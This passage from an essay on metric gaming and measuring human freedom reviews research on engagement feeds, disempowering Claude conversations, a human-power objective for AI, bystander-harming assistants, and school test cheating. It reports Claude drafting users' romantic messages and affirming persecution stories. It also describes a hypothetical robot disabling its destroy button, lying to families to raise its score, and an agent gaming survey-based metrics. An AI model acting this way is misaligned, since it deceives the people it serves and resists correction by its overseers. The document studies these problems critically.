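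YouTube had made a simpler version of the same inference. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a 2012 Google blog post that treated longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with the videos they had found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who become convinced that other media are lying stay on YouTube. That is one engineer's account, but people also keep watching things that make them anxious, so longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean they are happier.

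### A feed ranked by what users say they want

Facebook inferred what people valued from what they did. A platform could instead ask them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for two minutes.

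In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, before the user could see them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Comparing the two sets removes the effect of whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies had often mixed up with the effect of the algorithm.

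The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. After reading them, people thought worse of their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers also reported feeling more of every emotion, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because they thought a company would keep whatever brought users back.

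Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them. Yet in Twitter's own randomized experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. A company that treated time spent as a measure of satisfaction would have concluded that users preferred these tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the collected tweets that the participant said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed. It may also have contained more tweets that the participant already agreed with, which suggests that stated preferences also leave something out, such as contact with opposing views.

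Nobody used this third feed. The researchers reconstructed it from survey answers, selecting from about twenty tweets per person. A company searching millions of posts for those that users will endorse would apply far more optimization pressure, and writers would learn which posts were endorsed, just as they learned which ones drew comments. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that engagement and stated preference differ under the existing ranking, but weak evidence about what would happen if stated preference became the target. Stated preferences also don't measure capability, because they can adapt to deprivation.

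### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Unlike feeds, chatbots write new text for each user and can advise that user on what to do. Many developers train them partly on people's approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People choose between pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A single score cannot capture everything people care about, so training also reinforces traits that tend to win approval easily, such as an authoritative tone or agreement with the user.

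*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm of this kind in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade her that the forest is scrubland, or gradually pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she values. Or she might ask it, for lack of time, to draft a public comment, which then misstates her position.

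The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone believed or did afterwards, so they rated conversations mainly for their potential to disempower the user. They used Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy, to look for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality or in which the user handed over moral judgements or decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe form was the potential to distort reality, which was rated severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which the researchers treated as a risk factor. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness than in technical ones.

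Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations daily. In one cluster, Claude wrote every romantic message for users over 50 to more than 100 exchanges, including the emojis, and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". In other clusters, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, or called a partner "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users later wrote "it wasn't me" and regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted.

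In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower nevertheless received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. A developer who trained a chatbot only on user approval could therefore make it more disempowering while its satisfaction figures improved.

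Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may really want to defer. Someone who freely hands a decision to a chatbot, and would do so again after thinking it over, resembles the person who fasts by choice. Researchers cannot use the thumbs-up rates to tell her apart from someone who will regret it next week. The rates also come only from people who chose to leave feedback.

The same limitation affects the trend the study found. Moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the increase to those models, because different users may have started leaving feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more.

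Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of capability. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. The woman whose drafted comment misstates her view is disempowered, even though she could have written an accurate one. So a chatbot could do well on this measure without giving anyone new options, and an AI that gave people many new options could do badly if it deceived them.

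### A formula for human power

If approval, engagement and satisfaction are poor guides to freedom, a designer might try to score freedom itself. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called "empowerment". It measures how much a person's actions can influence the future state of her surroundings, whether or not anyone would want that state. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replace it with a human power metric, inspired by the capability approach, which scores how many possible goals people could attain. An AI system, which they call the robot, would then act to raise this score.

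The robot starts from a list of possible goals, each defined as the set of world states in which it counts as attained. It does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. It also needs a model of how the world works and of how a person would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes, habits and expectations of other people. For each goal, it estimates the chance that she would attain it if she tried. Delay lowers this number slightly, but the examples below ignore this effect.

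The next step combines the chances, written C, into one figure for the person:

individual power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, so each doubling of the number of options a person is certain to be able to achieve adds one bit. Suppose the list contains four goals: finishing school, seeing a doctor, taking a paid job and moving to the city.

| Chance of attaining each goal if she tries | Sum of squares | Individual power |
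|---|---|---|
| All four certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| All four at even odds | 1 | 0 bits |
| One certain, three impossible | 1 | 0 bits |
| All four at one in four | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The table leaves out any goal that her present situation already fulfils, as Heitzig and Potham do in some of their examples. The full metric includes at least one such goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.

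Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more. Without it, four goals at even odds would add up to 2, the same as two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham regard someone who can choose between two certain outcomes as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. They prove that this view, together with several other conditions, requires an exponent above 1. They choose 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits of power, and a person has −2 if chance alone picks one of the four.

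The robot then combines everyone's individual power, written I, into an aggregate:

aggregate power = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

Here ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. With ξ equal to 1, a person with no bits adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a person with one bit adds a half and a person with ten bits adds about a thousandth. The robot's goal is to make this sum small, and helping whoever has least reduces it most. Raising someone from 0 bits to 1 reduces the sum by a half, while raising someone from 3 bits to 4 reduces it by only a sixteenth. This is the opposite of the MPI's bias. Two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate of 1. If one drops to 1 bit and the other rises to 10, which is more than a thousand certain options, the aggregate still falls slightly below 1.

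The formula also partly protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to k other people who start at 1 bit can make up for cutting one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In an earlier paper they used a ξ of 1, which limits k to 1, so the robot could take away one person's last choice if this let it raise two others from 1 bit to 3. Protecting that person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. But at that value, one person at 1 bit would weigh as much in the sum as a million people at 2 bits, and the robot would have almost no reason to help the million until it had helped that one person.

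A last formula combines the aggregate over time and over uncertain futures, penalizing risky plans and periods of low power. The robot favours actions with a high long-term score but does not always take the highest-scoring one. This is partly because Heitzig and Potham expect their metric to miss some aspects of power, much as the omitted-attribute theorem would suggest.

### What such a robot would do well

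Because the metric allows for human error, the robot would avoid overwhelming people with choices. For example, a person might pick the option she wants 88 percent of the time from a menu of two, 60 percent from a menu of six and 28 percent from a menu of twenty. Her power would be 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the robot would offer about six. A robot that maximized the older empowerment measure would offer as many as it could.

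The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where the person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and delay does little harm, the robot asks once and then obeys. It would commit in advance to how it responds to commands, because people can attain more of their goals when they know what it will do. These results come from proofs about simple situations with one person and one robot.

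The main simulation, which is just as simple, comes from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). It tested an earlier version of the metric in a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells where characters move one step at a time. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the cell she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, so it treated reaching any open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn to help someone without guessing what she wants. The simulation included only one person, so it could not test how the formula divides power between people.

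### Where the power score and freedom separate

The formula uses the person's chances of reaching each goal with the robot's help, so dependence on the robot counts as power. If all four goals in the table are certain with the robot's help but each has only a 50 percent chance without it, the person scores 2 bits, the same as someone who could manage all four alone. If the robot instead taught her to reach each goal by herself 90 percent of the time, she would score 1.70 bits. The robot would therefore tend to do things for her instead of teaching her. The pupils in Turkey who got high practice grades with a chatbot and low exam scores without it would count as powerful by this metric as long as the chatbot remained available.

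Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or even turn against people. In a one-step version of the example, the robot would choose teaching only if it assumed a more than 20 percent chance of failing before she reached her goal. The full formula also counts the periods of low power after a breakdown, which would strengthen the case for teaching. But a designer would still have to exaggerate the risk of failure for a very reliable robot, and nobody has yet worked out by how much.

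Dependence also gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Under most assumptions it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to use it rarely enough, and that limit falls as people depend on the robot more. In a numerical case where the person has 100 units of power with the robot and 90 without, the limit is about one time in eleven. By the paper's approximation, doubling the gap to 20 would roughly halve it.

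Another problem is that every goal on the list counts the same. If the woman in the table could attain her four goals and nothing else, she would have 2 bits. Suppose the list also includes painting her front door in any of sixteen colours. A robot that made every colour available but cut her off from school, doctor, job and city would leave her with 4 bits. It might do this simply because paint costs less.

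Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the metric or let someone manipulate it, because some goals come in many more variations than others. One alternative they describe avoids the need for a list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But the score then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world. A model that recorded sixteen door colours but not whether a woman could leave her husband would have the same fault, even though nobody chose it. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it. This would make paint count for less, but it would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, since people who expect never to see a doctor may have stopped trying. A designer who wants school to count for more than paint has to say so, which means drawing up the kind of list that Sen and Nussbaum disagree about.

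The metric could also reward lying. Heitzig and Potham concede that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would let them attain less. For example, ten families might be able to dig a shared well, but each will help only if the others do. The robot could tell every family that the other nine had already agreed. The families would get their well and the metric would rise, but by Sharma and colleagues' definition all ten would be disempowered, because they had acted on a false picture of reality. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

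The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves. Even if it published all its scientific research, it might be the only one able to understand some of the results. It would withhold dangerous tools from people it expected to hurt themselves, since injured people can achieve fewer goals later. Many governments do the same with some drugs, but a robot with a pessimistic model of human behaviour could restrict people heavily to protect their future options.

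Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count such effects as defects, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the metric measures it. This defence is weak because the dispute is about whether the metric captures what matters about power, so a rise in the metric cannot settle whether deceiving the ten families was acceptable. Their call for independent attempts to break the whole system, including the robot's model of the world, is better justified. If that model overstated how capable people were, the robot could record a great deal of power that people did not have.

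### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate covers everyone the robot affects, but most AI assistants work for one user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how such assistants affect other people nearby. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms and popular times, making it harder for the rest of the team to meet, possibly without detecting the problem.

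They measured empowerment in the older sense, as the influence of a person's actions on where she ends up. Her empowerment is high if each of her possible moves leads to a different place, and zero if they all lead to the same place. They say an assistant "disempowers" a bystander if she has less empowerment over the course of a simulation than she would with an assistant that acts at random.

The simulations took place on a grid of five cells by five, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever one of them reached it, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment. Others learned to help the user reach the goal they inferred the user had. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and report how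 often the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The full range is 27 to 96 percent, but the range for assistants that maximized empowerment is only 27 to 56 percent. The 96 percent comes from assistants that pursued one inferred goal and could freeze people.

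The bystanders lost influence in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the simulation. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-pursuing assistants froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect these assistants treated her movements as interference. The empowerment-maximizing assistants may have had less reason to stop her because the software that calculated the user's empowerment already modeled her movements as random.

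Greater ability sometimes reduced harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, and when it maximized empowerment it harmed the bystander less often than one that had to push and pull boxes from the next cell. The choice of objective mattered most for the most capable assistants. When assistants could only move neighbouring boxes, the two objectives led to statistically similar rates of harm.

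Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. Maximizing a plain sum can also favor a very unequal trade. If both people have 1 bit of empowerment and an action would give the user 3 bits and the bystander none, the sum rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, with ξ equal to 1, would fall from 0 to about −0.17, so a robot using it would have reason not to take that action. No published simulation has tested their formula with several people. It would also require the robot to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many.

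In a grid world, researchers can change the objective and keep everything else the same, so Yang and colleagues could show that the harm came from what the assistant had learned to do and not merely from cramped surroundings. The simulations also prove, as even one clear case would, that an assistant can disempower someone without any instruction or wish to harm them.

Little can be inferred about real assistants from these percentages, because they are shares of layouts produced by one program, which deliberately boxed the user in at the start so that she would need help. The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by luck and sometimes freezes the bystander when it has the power to freeze people. This freezing lowers the standard in the last row, which may partly explain why the rate there is only 27 percent for the assistants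 that maximized empowerment.

The simulated people were also much simpler than real ones. Their freedom consisted of the cells they could reach within three steps, so the simulations could not distinguish a trivial option from an important one. The bystander followed a fixed rule for finding her way, and she couldn't complain, learn to avoid the assistant or ask its owner to switch it off. The manager's colleagues could do all three once they worked out why the meeting rooms were always full.

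## Better capability measures and independent checks

A researcher could check whether the scheduling assistant has reduced the freedom of the manager's colleagues by asking them whether they can still get a meeting room when they need one. Questions like this bring an indicator closer to the capability it is meant to measure. But someone still has to check that the answers are true, and the checkers need protection from anyone who would prefer different results.

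### Asking people what they can do

Health economists led by Joanna Coast developed the ICECAP questionnaires to measure capability in studies of health and social care. The version for adults has five questions with four answers each. The answers on independence range from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent". The other four questions cover security, love and friendship, achievement, and enjoyment. The score ranges from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability, and its weights come from a survey of the British public.

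The economist Paul Anand and colleagues wrote a longer questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list. The OxCAP-MH, a sixteen-question version derived from it, is meant for mental health research. Its questions include whether people can influence decisions that affect their local area and whether they are free to express their views.

Studies of these questionnaires have generally found that people give similar answers when asked again soon afterwards, and that people in worse health report less capability. These findings are reassuring, but they would also be expected if people were describing what they do instead of what they could do, because healthy people can usually do more and usually do more. When researchers asked people to think aloud while answering the ICECAP questions, some of them at times described what they already had instead of what they could have.

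Questions about particular obstacles leave less room for this confusion. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which supply much of the data for the global MPI, ask women who usually decides about their health care and whether permission, money or distance is a big problem when they need treatment. Suppose two women did not visit a clinic last year. If one reports no obstacles and the other says she would have needed her husband's permission, their answers show a difference in capability that a count of visits would miss.

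People's answers can still adapt to their circumstances. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The researchers then had everyone rate several imaginary people on the same scale. Many Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a character who had no way of being heard. When the researchers adjusted for how each respondent had rated the imaginary people, the Mexicans showed more say than the Chinese.

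This method corrects for different standards, but it does not help if someone has told people what to answer. An official who threatens to cancel a family's food ration over a latrine can also tell the family to say that nobody threatened them. A company that trained a chatbot to raise its users' ICECAP scores could end up with one that convinced them they were already as independent as anyone could be. Private interviews by outsiders would help uncover the official's threats but not the chatbot's influence, because its users would sincerely believe their answers.

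### Retesting pupils in India

Outside checks are easiest when there is a right answer. Madhya Pradesh, one of India's largest states, has tested all pupils in its government primary and middle schools every year since 2011. Teachers run the tests in their own schools and usually mark them too. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the average school score rose from 57 to 69 out of 100, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21 to 3 percent. Independent surveys over roughly the same period found much less improvement. The share of third-grade pupils in government schools who could read a second-grade text rose from 7 to 10 percent.

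Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, checked the 2017 results by giving pupils in 283 schools some of the same multiple-choice questions a month later, with outside supervision and marking. Pupils answered 64 percent of the mathematics questions correctly in the official results, but 25 percent in the retest. In Hindi the figures were 72 and 38 percent. The weakest pupils' scores were the most inflated, so the official results were least accurate for the children the tests were supposed to identify for extra help.

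In middle school classes where the state had required several versions of the test and marking by another school, the gap was half as large in mathematics and a quarter as large in Hindi. Pupils might have forgotten the material or tried less hard in the retest, but forgetting would have affected the other classes in the same schools about equally. Singh (2020) also reports that observers in 52 classrooms during the official tests saw pupils copying in nearly all of them, and that in 40 percent the teacher left the room for part of the test.

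Nobody earned a bonus for this cheating, and the results did not affect whether pupils moved up a grade. One teacher told Singh's team that if he reported his pupils' true level, "someone here from the administration with a stick" would demand an explanation. Fear of such questions was apparently enough to distort the scores, so the problem extends beyond cases where people are paid for results, as they were for vaccinations and enrolment.

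The official results still contained some information about how schools compared. Schools ranked in much the same order from year to year, and in a similar order on the official test and the retest. A government could therefore have used the ranking to decide where to send help, but not to judge whether learning had improved. Singh warns that the ranking might become unreliable if it were used this way. Teachers had inflated the absolute scores, which were what officials had paid attention to.

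### Tablets instead of paper

In 2019 Singh worked with the government of another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, to test a way to make cheating harder. Of the 2,462 schools in the experiment, all in one district, 1,694 gave their fourth-grade pupils the test on tablets. The other 768 gave it on paper, with three versions of each paper and outside marking. A local education official brought the tablets to each school and collected them afterwards. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Improving administrative data at scale* explains that a tablet makes copying harder because it shows one question at a time, and that teachers cannot change the answers later.

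Pupils who took the test on paper scored 21 to 28 percentage points higher than those who took it on tablets, depending on the subject. To find out which results were right, Singh's team supervised a retest on paper in 117 of the schools. The original paper tests had overstated performance by 16 to 20 points. The tablet scores were 2 to 4 points below the retest, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance or unfamiliarity with tablets.

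Singh also used a statistical method, first developed in Italy, that flags classrooms with high scores, few blank answers and suspiciously similar responses. It flagged 38 to 43 percent of classrooms that used paper and 2 to 5 percent of those that used tablets. Official scores were 17 to 21 points above the retest in flagged schools, with little difference in the others. A ministry could therefore find many of the worst cases without visiting every school. However, the method depends on careless cheating, and a language model could fill in answer sheets with believable mistakes.

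The tablets worked in a single test with no formal rewards or penalties attached. They protect against manipulation by pupils and teachers, but not by a ministry that controls the software and wants good results. An accurate score also doesn't improve a school by itself. *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2020) evaluated a programme of assessments, ratings and improvement plans in 1,774 Indian schools. Nearly all the schools completed the assessments, and the ratings were informative, but neither school management nor pupils' results improved.

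### What random back-checks cost

A back-check is a second visit to a small random sample of the people or places in the data. For a household survey, a different interviewer returns to some of the addresses and repeats a few questions whose answers should not have changed, such as how many children live there or whether the house has a toilet. If a fraction f of an interviewer's records are false and a supervisor checks k of them, then

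chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the records are false, ten checks have a 65 percent chance of finding a false record, and thirty have a 96 percent chance. If only one record in a hundred is false, thirty checks will probably find none. Back-checks are therefore good at catching widespread fabrication. They can catch it even if a language model has made the false records look plausible, because the second interviewer would find no such family at the address.

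Independent checks need not be expensive. Suppose a survey of 20,000 households costs $50 per interview, or $1 million in total. Short return visits to a tenth of the households, at $20 each, would add $40,000, or 4 percent.

Deterring cheating costs far more than measuring it. Inspecting a few hundred schools gives a useful estimate of how inflated a state's scores are. But Madhya Pradesh has about 110,000 government schools, so if inspectors visited 283 at random each year, a school could expect a visit about once in 390 years. If a school could gain $500 in grants by falsifying its records, the fine would have to be nearly $200,000 to deter it, and no village school could pay that. If inspectors visited one school in twenty, a fine of just over $10,000 would be enough, but they would have to make 5,500 visits a year.

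Singh recommends having outside organizations run sample surveys to measure the level and trend of achievement, and keeping the official tests for purposes that need data on every school. This arrangement would suit an AI agent told to improve pupils' learning. If the agent's score came only from the sample survey, it would gain nothing by inflating results at schools outside the sample. It would still gain by learning in advance which schools were sampled, so the survey team would have to keep the list secret from it. The agent could also exploit any weakness in the questions. A retest can establish that pupils really answered correctly, but a second visit to a family with an unused bank account would only confirm that the account exists.

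### Secrecy, randomization and their price

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes several ways to make a metric harder to game. He recommends that designers start by imagining how people would exploit it and fix what they can before anyone uses it. Designers could now also test a simulated version of the index with an AI agent and see what it tries. The remaining weaknesses need other defences, each of which has drawbacks.

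| Defence | How it hinders gaming | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the metric secret | People cannot aim at a formula they do not know | They cannot contest it, and they gradually work it out |
| Randomize components or weights | Gaming any one component may earn nothing | People may find it unfair, and the incentives fit the goal less well |
| Use many different measures | Fewer things go uncounted | Each measure needs its own protection, and people may not know what to aim for |
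| Settle the criteria afterwards | People cannot prepare for them | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can play favourites |

Secrecy works best when a metric is used once and then replaced, as with exam questions. It weakens with repeated use because people can compare their behaviour with their rewards. If a secret index is a weighted sum of ten indicators, an AI agent could calculate the weights exactly from the indicator values and scores of ten sufficiently different households.

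Secrecy harms the public most. After officials manipulated Sisbén scores, Colombia hid its new formula, which also made it harder for families to show that the government had scored them wrongly. Keeping a metric secret helps prevent citizens from gaming it, but it also shields the government from scrutiny, and governments can game metrics too.

Choosing at random which indicators count may deter a nervous head teacher from gaming them, but it does not deter software that is indifferent to risk. Suppose a ministry announces that it will judge an agent on three of ten indicators, chosen by lot at the end of the year. An agent that maximizes its expected score will behave exactly as if all ten counted equally, because each has the same chance of being chosen. Randomization is more useful for making better measurement affordable. A ministry that cannot pay for thorough interviews on thirty subjects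 might manage three, and as long as nobody knows in advance which three, all thirty will matter to the agent.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object to randomization because people have an interest in knowing how an institution will judge them, and a random rule denies them that knowledge.

Adding measures to an index reduces losses in the things it would otherwise leave out. Manheim points out that even a crude measure of time spent on art may stop a school from cutting art altogether. But testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat in all the tests. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Paul Niehaus and others which found that using more poverty indicators can make benefits reach the wrong people when officials are corrupt, because a longer list makes eligibility harder to verify.

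Manheim would leave only part of the metric, such as the weights, to be decided afterwards, by someone with no stake in the result. The ministry could publish the possible measures and the procedure at the start of the year, and the weights at the end. People would then know roughly what counts, and outsiders could eventually check the calculation. But the end of the year is too late for families waiting to learn whether they qualify for food aid.

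### A rule that expects people to game it

Designers may be able to publish a rule and still limit the damage from gaming. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) does this by estimating how hard each kind of behaviour is to fake and building those estimates into the rule.

Suppose an app pays people according to how they use their phones, and a person gets β shillings for each text she sends. Every additional text is more trouble than the last, so sending s more texts than she normally would costs her ½cs², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. She comes out furthest ahead when

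s = β ÷ c

If the app pays 3 shillings per text and c is 0.1, she sends 30 extra texts. If it pays 3 shillings per outgoing call and c is 3, she makes one extra call.

A standard statistical method looks at how people behave when nothing is at stake and chooses the weights that best predict what the decision-maker wants to know, such as their income. The method in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* chooses the weights that predict best after people have shifted their behaviour in response to those same weights:

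prediction = constant + β × (normal behaviour + β ÷ c)

Gaming does damage because some people find it easier than others. If everyone found it equally easy, they would all shift by the same amount, and the designer could subtract that amount. But someone with free time and a knack for technology may look richer than a busy person who is actually richer. The method therefore tends to move weight away from behaviours that some people can easily fake.

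In one of the paper's simulations, the standard rule put nearly all its weight on the behaviour that was easiest to manipulate. Its average squared error was 0.25 before people reacted to it and about 4,200 afterwards. Retraining the rule on the new behaviour, as companies often do, made it keep switching between two bad versions. The robust rule was less accurate than the standard rule before people reacted, with an error of 7.3, but far more accurate afterwards, with an error of 6.9.

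### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tried the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app like the ones Kenyan lenders use to set credit limits from data on phone use. In some weeks the app paid people to change a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones.

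In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard rule or the robust one, and showed some of them exactly how the rule worked. For income, the published standard rule paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts and deducted money for outgoing texts. The robust rule paid nothing for incoming texts and deducted less for outgoing ones.

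Across all the characteristics, the standard rule's typical error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23 percent. The published robust rule's typical error was $4.13, about 9 percent above that of the secret standard rule, so using it removed more than half of the increase. For income alone, the difference between the two published rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

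Neither rule predicted well. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in people's income, so the experiment is evidence about how well rules withstand gaming, not about whether phone data can identify the poor. The robust rule also needed weeks of costly experiments. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report a cheaper alternative, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The answers were far off in absolute terms. By the researchers' model, a rule based on them would still have captured about four-fifths of the improvement for income, but it would have been no better than the standard rule for intelligence.

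AI could make these estimates wrong by making gaming easier. A person who types every text may send 30 more, but someone whose software sends them automatically could send thousands. If c falls to a tenth of its old value, the shift in behaviour becomes ten times as large. Moderate errors in estimating c may be tolerable. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version of the paper, assuming that gaming was twice as hard as it was raised the squared error from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with 3,961 for the standard rule. But a designer who measured the difficulty before such software became common could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

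A more basic problem with applying the method to capabilities is that nobody has a list of people's true capabilities. Björkegren and colleagues could train their rule because they had asked participants about their incomes, so they knew what a correct guess was. A government could conduct long, private interviews with a few thousand people and treat their answers as the truth, but the rule could then be no more accurate than the interviews.

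The method also works better for deciding who gets a benefit than for measuring poverty. It makes sense to give radios and bicycles little weight in an eligibility formula, because families can easily hide them. But giving safe water little weight in the MPI because a ministry can easily supply it would wrongly imply that water matters less to people.

### Mexico abolishes its poverty evaluator

Any method needs someone who will apply it even when the result is unwelcome. Mexico founded the National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL) in 2005. CONEVAL set the criteria for the country's official multidimensional poverty measure and evaluated social programmes. UNICEF's *A review of the use of multidimensional poverty measures* (2021) listed Mexico as its example of monitoring poverty under an autonomous body.

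CONEVAL's autonomy had limits. In 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's government replaced the agency's head, Gonzalo Hernández Licona, shortly after he criticized cuts to its budget. In late 2024 Mexico changed its constitution to abolish CONEVAL and several other autonomous agencies. CONEVAL (2025) responded with a public call to continue and strengthen two decades of work measuring poverty. In June 2025 the lower house of Congress voted 353 to 126 to give CONEVAL's functions to the national statistics institute, INEGI, according to the Cámara de Diputados (2025). INEGI took over on 17 July and promised independence, transparency and replicable results, as LatinNews' *In brief* (2025) reported.

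Supporters of the reform argued that the autonomous agencies were expensive and duplicated work done elsewhere. The argument has some merit in CONEVAL's case, since INEGI already ran the household survey behind the poverty figures. Most of the other abolished agencies were to lose their work to government ministries, as Mexico News Daily explained. INEGI is autonomous under the constitution, which makes it a safer place for a poverty measure than a ministry. The Chamber of Deputies said its vote aimed to let INEGI take on the new work without harming its autonomy or technical quality.

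Opponents answered that CONEVAL already provided reliable and objective information, according to Mexico News Daily. Having two institutions also let one question the other. In 2016 INEGI changed how its interviewers checked reported incomes, and CONEVAL publicly objected that the new figures could not be compared with the old ones. INEGI now both collects the data and calculates poverty, so such an objection would have to come from inside INEGI or from people with no official role. CONEVAL's other task, evaluating government programmes, is also an awkward fit for a statistics office, which depends on good relations with the ministries it would have to criticize.

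INEGI published its first poverty figures in August 2025, and they were very good news for the government. Mexico Daily Post's *Verified explains* (2025) reports that 38.5 million people were in multidimensional poverty, almost 18 percent fewer than in the previous measurement. There is little evidence of manipulation, although a large fall in the first figures after a change of evaluator is bound to arouse suspicion. INEGI published its computer code and standard errors, and analysts attributed the fall mainly to higher wages, according to Particle.news' *INEGI Reports Poverty at 29.6% in 2024, Highlights Persistent Social Gaps*.

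*El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025), by the Mexican think-tank group Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia, reached a similar judgement. It praised INEGI's professionalism and accepted that poverty had fallen, but found that some indicators, including those on access to health care and water, still needed work to be comparable with earlier years. It also asked for a regular technical dialogue.

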